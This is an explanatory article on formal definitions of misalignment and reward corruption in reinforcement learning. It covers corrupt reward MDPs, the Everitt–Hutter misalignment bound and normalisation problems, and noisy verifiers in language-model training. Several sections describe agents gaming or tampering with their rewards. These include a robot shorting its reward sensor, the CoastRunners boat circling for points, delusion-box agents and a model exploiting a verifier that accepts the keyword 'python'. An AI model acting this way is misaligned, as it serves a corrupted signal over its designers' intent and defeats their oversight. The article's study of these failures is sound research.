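# Formal definitions of misalignment and reward corruption in reinforcement learning

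## Reinforcement learning and the gap between reward and intention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a numerical signal, the reward. The designers choose the source of the reward, which may be a person who presses a button after good behaviour or a second program that grades the results. Because the designers don't specify the behaviour itself, the reward has to reflect everything they want. Often it doesn't, because a sensor fails or the score leaves out something that mattered. "Misalignment" and "reward corruption" are two of the names for the resulting gap between the reward and what the designers want. Most attempts to define this gap exactly start from the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice.

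### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a rule for where the agent starts, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. Rewards can depend on the state, the action and the next state, but Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, let them depend only on the state. They point out that this makes little formal difference, since a model with more states can imitate the other versions.

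A hypothetical household robot chooses one of three rooms and stays there. It earns a reward of 0.8 per step in the kitchen, where there is work to do, 0.2 in the hall, and 0 in the shower.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which an agent picks its actions: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. One run of a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return of that run is their discounted sum:

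$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

Chance enters through the transitions and sometimes through the policy, so two runs of the same policy can return different amounts. The value of the policy is its expected return, the average over possible runs weighted by their probability:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]$$

A reward of $r$ at every step adds up to $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10r$ for $\gamma=0.9$. Counting from the robot's arrival in the room, the kitchen is worth 8, the hall 2 and the shower 0. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the kitchen and the hall has a value of 5, although each run returns either 8 or 2.

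### Where a policy spends its time

Another way to describe a policy is by the states it visits and what it does there. The occupancy measure, in the form that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses, is

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{P}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

It is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the coin-tossing robot, the total is 5 in the kitchen, 5 in the hall and 0 in the shower. The entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, which is 10 here. Dividing each entry by that sum gives a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Adding up the probabilities of all the actions in each state then gives the state-visit distribution, which is the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in each state.

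The usefulness of this lies in one identity. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who call the entries visit counts, write the value of a policy as

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,\eta^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times the occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$, which counts visits to each pair. Value is therefore linear in the reward, and $\eta^\pi$ accounts for all the effects of time and chance. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function on those states and actions. The policy can also be recovered from its occupancy measure, as $\pi(a\mid s)=\eta^\pi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\eta^\pi(s,a')$ in any state the agent reaches. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the possible occupancy measures for a finite MDP form a convex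 polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents. Finding the best policy is then a linear program that maximizes value over this polytope.

The identity also settles which changes to a reward are harmless. Multiply every reward by a positive number $c$ and add a constant $b$, so that $R'=cR+b$. Then

$$J_{R'}(\pi)=c\,J_R(\pi)+\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the same for all policies, because all of them have the same total of visits, and multiplying by a positive $c$ keeps the order. With $c=10$ and $b=-3$ the robot's rewards become 5, −1 and −3 and the values of the rooms 50, −10 and −30. The kitchen still comes first and the shower last. (A negative $c$ would reverse the order.)

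This holds for a continuing task, one that never ends. If the agent can end the episode, the added constant accumulates with every extra step, so the ranking can change. A robot that loses 1 for each step in a maze does best to leave quickly. If 2 is added to each of those rewards, the robot gains 1 per step and does best to stay in the maze.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that designers can also add a reward for moving between states without changing which policy is optimal, provided the addition is a difference in "potential". They assign a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any other transformation may make a bad policy optimal.

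### One reward function, two jobs

An MDP has a single reward function, which is both the signal the agent receives and the standard for judging the agent. Using one function for both is convenient when the signal is correct, but any error in the signal is also an error in the standard.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the robot observes the maximum reward. Suppose this happens to the robot with the three rooms, and its sensor reads 1 in the shower. An MDP cannot represent this reward as wrong. If $R(\text{shower})=1$, the shower is the optimal room, and a robot that stays there makes no mistake. If $R(\text{shower})=0$, the model leaves out the short circuit and so cannot explain why the robot stays there.

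The remedy of Everitt and colleagues is to write down two reward functions. A dot marks the true one, $\dot R$, which states what the designers want. A hat marks the observed one, $\hat R$, which is what the agent receives. (They connect the two with a corruption function, which turns the true reward of each state into the observed one.) For the robot the two functions are:

| Room | True reward $\dot R$ | Observed reward $\hat R$ | True loss per step against the kitchen |
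|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the shower, because the observed reward there is 1, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 elsewhere. It then loses 0.8 of true reward at every step.

The size of the sensor's error is not what does the damage. Had the fault added 1 in every room, the readings would be 1.8, 1.2 and 1, and the robot would still work in the kitchen, by the argument about constants. The trouble is that the error sits in one room. Since value is linear in reward, the amount by which the observed value of a policy overstates its true value is

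$$J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\dot R}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\hat R(s)-\dot R(s)\big)\,\eta^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For the kitchen policy this is 0, and for the shower policy, with $\gamma=0.9$, it is 10. An error in a state the agent never enters has no effect, but a search for high observed reward favours policies that spend their time in states where that reward is too high.

Reward corruption differs from ordinary noise. Most reinforcement-learning methods tolerate a noisy reward because readings that are too high as often as they are too low average out. Everitt and colleagues stress that a corrupted reward may be wrong even on average. Repeated visits to the shower do not correct the error, because each one yields another reading of 1.

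### What the agent sees, and what it loses

In an ordinary MDP, the agent sees the full state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives an observation that depends on the state but may omit information. For example, a robot's camera images may look the same in a dark kitchen and a dark hall. The latest observation is then a poor basis for choosing an action, so the policy has to use the agent's whole history of observations and actions.

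Everitt and colleagues use history-based policies for a milder case, in which the agent observes its state and only the true reward is hidden. The agent chooses each action based on the states it has been in, the actions it has taken and the rewards it has observed. These observed rewards are written with a hat to distinguish them from the true rewards. The robot can tell that it is in the shower and that the sensor reads 1, but its history doesn't show whether the sensor is broken or the designers really do value its being in the shower.

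Regret measures what such an agent gives up. Fix an environment and a starting state, and let $\dot G_t(\pi)$ be the expected total of true reward, this time without discounting, that policy $\pi$ collects there up to time $t$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy for which that total is largest. The regret of $\pi$ is then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\pi)=\dot G_t(\pi^*)-\dot G_t(\pi)$$

Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy that knows the environment. Over 100 steps, the robot in the shower has a regret of 80 and a robot in the kitchen has none. Computing regret from the observed rewards instead would give no regret in the shower and a regret of 20 in the kitchen.

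The agent usually does not know which environment it is in, so Everitt and colleagues also define worst-case regret, the largest regret the policy could have in any environment of a given class. Suppose the class contains two environments, one in which the sensor is broken and one in which the shower is truly worth 1. Going to the shower has a worst-case regret of 0.8 per step, and going to the kitchen has one of 0.2. By this measure the kitchen is the better choice, even though its reading is lower.

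### Rats, self-deluding agents and a boat

The best-known case of a reward signal separated from its purpose comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. The discovery was partly luck. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's own account, in which an electrode missed its target and the rat kept returning to the corner where it had received a mild shock. The researchers later withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms and a shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without reaching the food. The first rat given a lever to stimulate its own brain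 did so about once every five seconds.

Writers on AI tend to tell a harsher version than Olds did. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that rats in later experiments preferred stimulation to food to the point of starvation. In Olds's account, the rat with the lever pressed it about seven more times after the current stopped and then went to sleep.

The word "wireheading" came later, from science fiction. Larry Niven coined "wirehead", and his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* begins with a man who starved to death while a current ran into the pleasure centre of his brain. AI researchers adopted the word for a machine that seizes its own reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses it for a reinforcement-learning agent's incentive to shortcut its reward sensor.

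In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets each agent overwrite its own inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as one of those inputs, so once it is confident enough that the box exists, it sets the reward to 1, the maximum, and leaves it there. They argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would also use the box, and that only an agent built to seek knowledge would not use it constantly. These agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run, so the result concerns what maximising reward implies and gives little evidence about what a practical system would learn to do.

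The standard practical example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. This required neither great intelligence nor tampering with the score. The game was working correctly, and circling earned more points than completing the course.

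### Words that overlap

Skalse and colleagues call the boat's behaviour reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues list it as reward misspecification and then model it as corruption, with a high observed reward on the loop and a true reward of 0. DeepMind (2020) counts it as specification gaming and attributes it to a "shaping" reward, one that designers add to guide the agent along the way. The shaping went wrong because the targets added different totals to different courses. By the theorem on potentials, a reward built from potentials would have added the same total to every course the boat could steer.

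The term "wireheading" is also used inconsistently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that some use it for tampering with the program that computes the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) limits it to interference with the measurement of reward, which it treats as a form of reward hacking. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to agents that exploited a "satiation" signal they could refill themselves, even though the total reward available from that signal was provably capped. Skalse and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between tampering and other reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state records its effects.

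The robot example helps separate "misalignment", "corruption", "tampering" and "hacking". The robot's table of rewards would look the same if water had shorted the sensor, if a programmer had typed 1 instead of 0, or if the robot had opened its own casing and fixed the reading at 1. All three are corruption in the broad sense, which covers any difference between observed and true reward, whatever the cause. The typing error is also misspecification, and opening the casing is tampering, because the agent interfered with the process that produces its reward. Walking into a shower that happens to short the sensor is harder to classify. The robot is hacking its reward when it leaves the kitchen for the shower, because it gains observed reward and loses true reward. Misalignment, in its strictest sense, is the expected difference between the agent's score and the designer's score for the same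 history.

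## Misalignment defined as a distance between two goals

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) defines misalignment in the strict sense as the average gap between the agent's score and the designer's over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. The designer may be a person, an organisation or a country, provided it has a single utility function, which scores a whole history. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's utility function is the return.

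Their agent is an ideal one. It holds probabilities over many hypotheses about its environment, updates them on what it observes, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. Everitt and Hutter admit that practical agents rarely reason this way, but expect agents to come closer to it as they grow more intelligent. (Whether a trained agent has a utility function at all is a separate dispute.)

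### Putting both goals in the same terms

The two utility functions take different inputs. The designer's, $\dot u$, scores the sequence of world states $s_{1:\infty}$, since people care about what really happens. The agent never sees those states in full, so its own function, $\tilde u$, scores the history $h=a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ of its actions $a$ and percepts $e$. A percept is whatever reaches the agent in one step, usually an observation and a reward. Before they subtract one score from the other, Everitt and Hutter convert the designer's function into a function of the agent's history:

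$$\dot u_{\text{obs}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\dot u(s_{1:\infty})\mid h\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the true environment, which gives the real probabilities of states and percepts. The converted utility averages the designer's score over all the state sequences that could have produced the history.

Suppose someone carries the robot at random into the dark kitchen or the dark hall, which its camera cannot tell apart, and its sensor reads 0.5 in both. The true rewards, 0.8 and 0.2, average 0.5, so the converted utility equals the reading and the gap is zero. Without the conversion, the gap would be 0.3 in either room, and the robot would count as misaligned only because it did not know which room it was in. Everitt and Hutter justify the conversion by arguing that alignment concerns whether the agent strives for the true utility given what it knows. Their formula departs slightly from that description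 because it uses the real probabilities, while the agent plans with its own beliefs. A robot with the right utility function and wrong beliefs therefore has no misalignment, and its mistakes show up as poor performance.

The misalignment of an agent that starts with policy $\pi$ is then

$$M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\,\big|\dot u_{\text{obs}}(h)-\tilde u(h)\big|\;\Big|\;\mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi)\Big]$$

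$\mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi)$ means that someone installs $\pi$ at the first step. The policy may change afterwards, for instance if the environment damages the agent, and the expectation includes the consequences. Alignment is $-M(\pi)$, so a perfectly aligned agent scores zero and every other agent scores less. The absolute value prevents histories that the agent overrates from cancelling histories that it underrates.

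### True value, µ-intelligence and the bound

Two further quantities connect this distance to how useful the agent is. The true value of the agent is the designer's expected utility, and its "µ-intelligence" is its own expected utility in the true environment:

$$\dot V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\dot u\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi)],\qquad \tilde V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\tilde u\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi)]$$

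The name "µ-intelligence" alludes to Legg–Hutter intelligence, which measures how well an agent does across unknown environments, whereas µ-intelligence measures its success in the actual environment. Building in knowledge of that environment will typically raise an agent's µ-intelligence, while its Legg–Hutter intelligence falls or stays the same. The word "intelligence" can mislead here because µ-intelligence depends on the units of the agent's utility. An agent that receives an extra reward of 1 at every step gains µ-intelligence without becoming any smarter.

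Everitt and Hutter prove that true value is at least µ-intelligence minus misalignment:

$$\dot V(\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde V(\pi)-M(\pi)$$

The proof begins by replacing the designer's utility with its converted form. Averaging $\dot u$ within each history and then averaging over histories gives the same result as averaging it directly (the law of total expectation), so $\dot V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\dot u_{\text{obs}}]$. With every expectation taken under $\mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi)$, the rest is:

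$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot V &= \tilde V-(\tilde V-\dot V)\\
&\ge \tilde V-\big|\tilde V-\dot V\big|\\
&= \tilde V-\big|\mathbb{E}[\tilde u-\dot u_{\text{obs}}]\big|\\
&\ge \tilde V-\mathbb{E}\big|\tilde u-\dot u_{\text{obs}}\big| \;=\; \tilde V-M
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds and subtracts µ-intelligence. The second holds because no number exceeds its absolute value. The third expresses both values as expectations and combines them. The last holds because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values.

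The first step of the proof has a small gap because it conditions the converted utility on the starting policy, which the definition of the conversion does not do. This makes no difference if nothing can alter the policy, because the policy then adds no information about the states once the actions are in the history. But if a hidden state can alter the policy, an action that is unlikely under the starting policy is evidence of that state. Adding $\mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi)$ to the definition of the conversion repairs the proof.

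The bound is exact when the agent's utility is never below the designer's on any history that occurs, and loose otherwise, sometimes very loose. Everitt and Hutter point out that an unintelligent agent with a bad goal may still do useful things, and in 2018 they thought this was true of most AI systems. For example, if the robot's sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and the robot cannot work out how to open the kitchen door, its µ-intelligence is 0 and its misalignment is 0.8. The bound then guarantees only that the robot's true value is at least −0.8, when it is in fact 0.8, the highest possible.

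They do not expect highly intelligent agents to have this luck, and forecast that such agents' true value "will likely decrease rapidly with increasing misalignment". The inequality does not imply this forecast. The same argument with the signs reversed gives $\dot V\le\tilde V+M$, so a large misalignment allows a low true value but does not require one.

### The three rooms

The robot with the short-circuiting shower gives the simplest test. Since it stays in one room, its utility can be the reward per step: 0.8, 0.2 and 1 for kitchen, hall and shower, against the designer's 0.8, 0.2 and 0. (None of the arithmetic from here on comes from Everitt and Hutter.)

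A robot that always chooses the shower has a true value of 0, a µ-intelligence of 1 and a misalignment of 1, so the bound is $0\ge 1-1$. A robot that chooses uniformly among the rooms has a true value of $(0.8+0.2+0)/3=1/3$ and a µ-intelligence of $(0.8+0.2+1)/3=2/3$. The scores differ only in the shower, by 1, so this robot's misalignment is 1/3 and the bound is $1/3\ge 2/3-1/3$. The bound holds with equality in both cases because the faulty sensor never reads too low.

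The two robots have the same pair of utility functions, but one is three times as misaligned as the other, because misalignment in this sense depends on both goals and behaviour. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents the agent's optimising power with a number $k\ge 0$. The agent has a value function $g$, the world starts with a probability distribution $p$ over states, and $\Omega_k(g,p)$ is the distribution after the agent has optimised. With $k=0$ the distribution stays at $p$. If $p$ is uniform over the rooms, the robot's misalignment is 1/3 at $k=0$ and rises towards 1 as the robot gets better at reaching the shower, though its goal never changes.

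### The choice of scale

Raw utilities are a flawed measure because they can differ even when the robot's behavior doesn't. If a sensor added 1 to its reading in every room, the robot would still work in the kitchen, but its misalignment would be 1, the same as that of the robot in the shower. Multiplying every reading by ten would also make the distance large.

Everitt and Hutter deal with this by convention, shifting and rescaling both utility functions so that each has an expected value of 0 and an expected square of 1 under $\mu$. Those expectations depend on the agent's policy as well as the environment, but Everitt and Hutter don't say which policy they use.

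The natural reading would be that utilities are normalised under the agent's own policy, since misalignment itself uses that policy. But this sets both expected utilities to 0, so true value and µ-intelligence are 0 for every agent. The bound becomes $0\ge 0-M$, which holds for any non-negative $M$ and carries no information. The normalisation is also undefined for the robot that always chooses the shower, which the definition should count as misaligned, because the robot's utility is certain and a variance of zero cannot be rescaled to 1.

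A fixed reference policy avoids both problems. One such policy chooses each room with equal probability. Under it, the designer's utilities have a mean of 1/3 and the robot's a mean of 2/3, and both standard deviations are about 0.34. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives normalised utilities for kitchen, hall and shower of about 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98 for the designer, and 0.39, −1.37 and 0.98 for the robot. The gaps are 0.98, 0.98 and 1.96, so the misalignment of a uniform choice is their average, about 1.31.

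That number has a ceiling. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two utilities under the reference policy. For utilities with mean 0 and variance 1,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}|\tilde u-\dot u_{\text{obs}}|\big)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde u-\dot u_{\text{obs}})^2\big]\;=\;1+1-2\rho$$

so misalignment is at most $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Perfectly correlated goals have no misalignment, and perfectly opposed ones have at most 2. In the three rooms $\rho$ is only about 0.04, which puts the ceiling at 1.39, a little above the actual 1.31.

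The ceiling applies only while the agent behaves like the reference policy. The choice of reference also matters a good deal, as a second candidate shows, a fair coin toss between the kitchen and the hall:

| Policy of the robot | Misalignment, raw utilities | Scale from a uniform choice | Scale from a kitchen–hall coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always kitchen | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Uniform choice | 0.33 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
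| Always shower | 1 | 1.96 | 3.33 |

The two goals have a correlation of 1 under the coin toss, because it visits only the kitchen and the hall, and the sensor is right in both. The ceiling is therefore 0, but a robot that goes to the shower has a misalignment of 3.33. Designers who compare the goals only on familiar behaviour would find no difference between them.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which concerns coordination among many agents, handles scale differently by defining alignment directly as a correlation between objectives. The definition includes a probability measure and requires non-zero variances, and the paper notes that constant objectives need a distance instead. This is more explicit than Everitt and Hutter's convention, but someone still has to choose the measure.

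*ARCANE* (2025), a framework in which a manager gives worker agents a proxy for a stakeholder's utility, measures the expected squared difference between the proxy and the true utility. A second test compares only rankings. The proxy is functionally aligned if it ranks the outcomes that the agents' policies reach in the same order as the true utility. A sensor that adds 1 to every reading passes this test. But when outcomes are uncertain, a proxy can pass and still lead to the wrong choice. If the sensor read 0.8 in the kitchen, 0.7 in the hall and 0 in the shower, the order would be correct, but the robot would prefer the hall for certain (0.7) to an even chance of kitchen or shower (0.4). The designers would prefer the gamble, because its true expected utility is 0.4 and the hall's is 0.2.

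### Goals that differ where the agent never goes

A robot that works in the kitchen and has never found the shower is a hard case for the definition. In raw utilities, its misalignment is 0 and its true value is 0.8, but it would leave for the shower as soon as it learned what the sensor does there.

Most people who call a system misaligned want a warning about what it would do with more knowledge or more freedom, but the definition averages over the policy the system already follows. Everitt and Hutter seem to want this warning too, since they describe the reward functions of existing systems as poorly aligned "if optimized in the extreme", which refers to a policy those systems do not follow. The robot's misalignment of zero is still defensible if it will never reach the shower, because it does what its designers want and the false reading there has no consequences.

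The scale from a uniform choice makes the kitchen robot's misalignment 0.98, even though the kitchen sensor is perfectly accurate. This appears to supply the missing warning, but it arises because the false reading in the shower raises the robot's average utility, so the kitchen stands out less for the robot than for the designers. The bound also becomes loose, with a guarantee of −0.59 against a true value of 1.37. A more direct remedy is to report misalignment for several policies, including the one that is best under the agent's own goal. For this pair of goals, that gives 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, which together convey the danger better than either number alone.

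### Agents that do not protect their goal

The robot could also start with a working sensor and the designer's exact utility function, then lose that goal. The shortest way to the kitchen leads through the shower, where water rewires the robot so that its only goal is to stand there. If the robot never considers that its goal might change, it takes this route and stays in the shower forever.

The definition uses the robot's initial utility function. That function agrees with the designer's on every history, so misalignment is 0. Both functions assign a score of 0 to what happened, and the bound becomes $0\ge 0-0$. The failure appears only as low µ-intelligence, because the robot did badly by its initial utility function, under which a detour would have earned it 0.8 per step.

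Everitt and Hutter call this "meta-misalignment", a lack of desire to stay aligned. They say the agent can be described as incompetent, because it fails to optimise its utility function, or as misaligned, because its actions reveal that it doesn't care about preserving that function. Whether an agent foresees changes to its utility function, which they call self-corruption awareness, depends on how it plans. They consider these failures often much worse than other accidents. A robot that breaks its camera usually leaves the world about as it would have been without the robot, but one with a corrupted goal keeps working and may make the world much worse by the standard of its original goal.

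The second description fits ordinary usage better, since designers would hardly call a robot aligned while it stands in the shower and resists being moved. Capturing this description would require measuring misalignment again with the robot's new utility function. The misalignment is then 1 if standing in the shower now has utility 1 for the robot.

### How much misalignment a catastrophe needs

Under this definition, misalignment is a matter of degree, so any imperfect agent is somewhat misaligned. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe require much more than that. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to the claim that misaligned agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He observes that an agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody would infer from this that it will seize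 control of the world.

He describes two stronger conditions that might support the inference. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent assigns far less disvalue than it should to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighs the disvalue of disempowerment. Rapid swamping can occur without catastrophic underweighting. Suppose the designers and the agent both value disempowerment at −1,000, but the agent also assigns a value of 0.01 to each extra cup of green tea, which the designers value at zero. If the agent can produce at most a thousand extra cups, their total value to it is 10, far too little to outweigh disempowerment. If it can produce a million, their total value is 10,000, which is more than enough. The error per cup is the same in both cases, and only the amount of tea the agent can produce differs.

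Expected misalignment is an average, so it doesn't separate these conditions from harmless error. An agent whose score is off by 0.01 on every history has a misalignment of 0.01, and so does an agent whose score is right on 99 histories out of 100 and off by 1 on the last. If that last history is the disempowerment of humanity, only the second agent is the kind Thorstad's opponents fear. The squared gap in *ARCANE* does distinguish the two, since it is 0.0001 for the first agent and 0.01 for the second.

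*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) uses a probability instead of an average difference. A "verifier" labels each sequence of states as aligned with human interests or not, and a distribution over sequences is $\delta$-aligned if a random draw from it is aligned with probability $1-\delta$. With a verifier that rejects only catastrophes, the first agent has $\delta=0$ and the second $\delta=0.01$. The strictest version requires every optimum of the agent's objective to avoid catastrophe, which is what the paper takes most verbal accounts of the alignment problem to mean. The difficulty is then in specifying the verifier, since people often have an intuitive idea of what it should reject but cannot write it as a program.

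Real systems may not be misaligned to the degree that Thorstad's two conditions describe. Everitt and Hutter list many shortcuts to reward, most of them hypothetical, and judge the misalignment almost complete in each, because the shortcut removes nearly all the agent's incentive to serve the designer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) derives necessary and sufficient conditions, in one model, for an incomplete proxy of human utility to cause arbitrarily large losses of that utility. Thorstad accepts that goals will go wrong to some extent, but asks for a reason to expect errors this large. He argues that language models understand human values too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the consequences. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if told only to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave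 sensible moral reasons.

The reply is evidence about what the model understands. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, understanding is part of the agent's beliefs, while misalignment concerns its utility function, so an agent could predict its designers' objections perfectly and give them no weight. Thorstad's point is stronger for a system that takes its goal from an instruction and interprets it than for one that optimises a numerical reward directly. But he is right that non-zero misalignment does not establish the premise the catastrophe argument needs.

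### What the successor kept

Everitt and Hutter state on the front page of the 2018 report that their later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, supersedes it. The later paper drops the misalignment distance, true value and µ-intelligence. It still distinguishes the agent's reward from the user's utility, but instead of measuring the gap between them, it uses a diagram of causes and effects to analyze whether the agent has an incentive to influence the process that produces its reward. Some of the older concepts remain under new names. For example, the "corruption aware" agent becomes "TI-aware" and later "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency.

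The change removes the problem of scale, because the designer's utility and the agent's reward no longer need common units to determine whether such an incentive exists. It also narrows the subject, since the successor separates tampering from "reward gaming", the exploitation of a badly chosen reward, and so excludes cases like the CoastRunners boat. The 2018 distance also applies to the boat, provided someone can say how much the designers would have valued finishing the race.

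## Reward corruption defined, and why it cannot be overcome in general

Measuring the distance between two goals requires knowing both, but an agent with a faulty sensor sees only the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues ask whether such an agent can still learn to perform well under the true reward, and they call this the reward corruption problem.

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a finite set $\mathcal R$ of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and one new part, the corruption function $C$. This takes a state and its true reward and returns the reading:

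$$\mu=\langle S,A,\mathcal R,T,\dot R,C\rangle,\qquad \hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

For the robot with the three rooms, the corruption function is

$$C_{\text{kitchen}}(r)=r,\qquad C_{\text{hall}}(r)=r,\qquad C_{\text{shower}}(r)=1$$

The last entry also specifies what the observed reward would be if the shower's true reward were different. If the designers came to value showering at 0.6, the stuck sensor would still read 1. A sensor with crossed wires, $C_{\text{shower}}(r)=1-r$, would also read 1 today, but 0.4 after the change.

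### The cause drops out

In any one world, the corruption function is applied only to the actual true reward of each state, so the stuck sensor and the crossed wires produce the same readings. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that they could equally have defined the model with two reward functions, $\dot R$ and $\hat R$, and left the corruption implicit in the difference between them. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition, with $C$ standing for the observed reward function.

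The model specifies how the observed reward differs from the true reward but not why, so it represents misspecification, a sensor fault and a seized reward signal in the same way. It also covers a robot that infers its reward from a supervisor's actions and always misreads one of them. Everitt and colleagues call the source of the corruption "unimportant" in the standard model.

This generality is useful for proving theorems, since one proof covers every cause of corruption. It is less useful to an engineer, because the repair depends on the cause. A typing error is corrected by editing a line, and a short circuit by waterproofing the sensor. The cause is also evidence about which readings to distrust. If water caused the fault, for example, the false readings more likely came from the shower than from the kitchen. The model leaves out this evidence unless someone builds it into the set of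 worlds the agent considers possible.

### Noise that keeps the order

Noise averages out and corruption need not, and recent work on language models makes the difference exact. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks such as mathematics and code, with a reward of 1 if an automatic checker, the verifier, accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. If an error depends on nothing except whether the answer is right, the expected reading is

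$$\mathbb E[\hat r\mid\dot r]=\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\dot r$$

This has the form $cR+b$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as $c$ is positive. With $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.3$, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so right answers still pay better. (If the two rates add up to more than 1, $c$ is negative and the ranking reverses.)

Someone who knows both rates can correct for the noise on average by subtracting $\rho^+$ from each reading and dividing by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an unbiased reward of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a rule that flips all the verdicts on a group of answers together with probability $p$. The expected direction of learning stays the same for any $p$ below one half,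 but according to the paper, this result depends on the flipping rule and need not hold for erroneous verifiers in general.

The condition behind all of this fails in the shower, where the reading depends on the room as well as on the true reward, so no single $c$ and $b$ fit both the kitchen and the shower. Knowing the exact fault doesn't recover the lost information either. Everitt and colleagues set aside the case where the designers know the exact relation between observed and true reward, because the designers could then define a correct reward function. That works if different true rewards give different readings. But a sensor stuck at 1 gives the same reading for every true reward, so designers who know about the fault can only ignore the reading.

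Results reported by Gupta and Joshi show how much it matters whether a model can learn to exploit reward errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 percent on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were inverted for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.85 percent with correct rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the success rate fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent when a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python". A model can learn to trigger that error by writing the keyword, but it can't learn to trigger random errors. The tasks differ, so the two losses are not strictly comparable. Random errors can also do serious damage, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were wrong.

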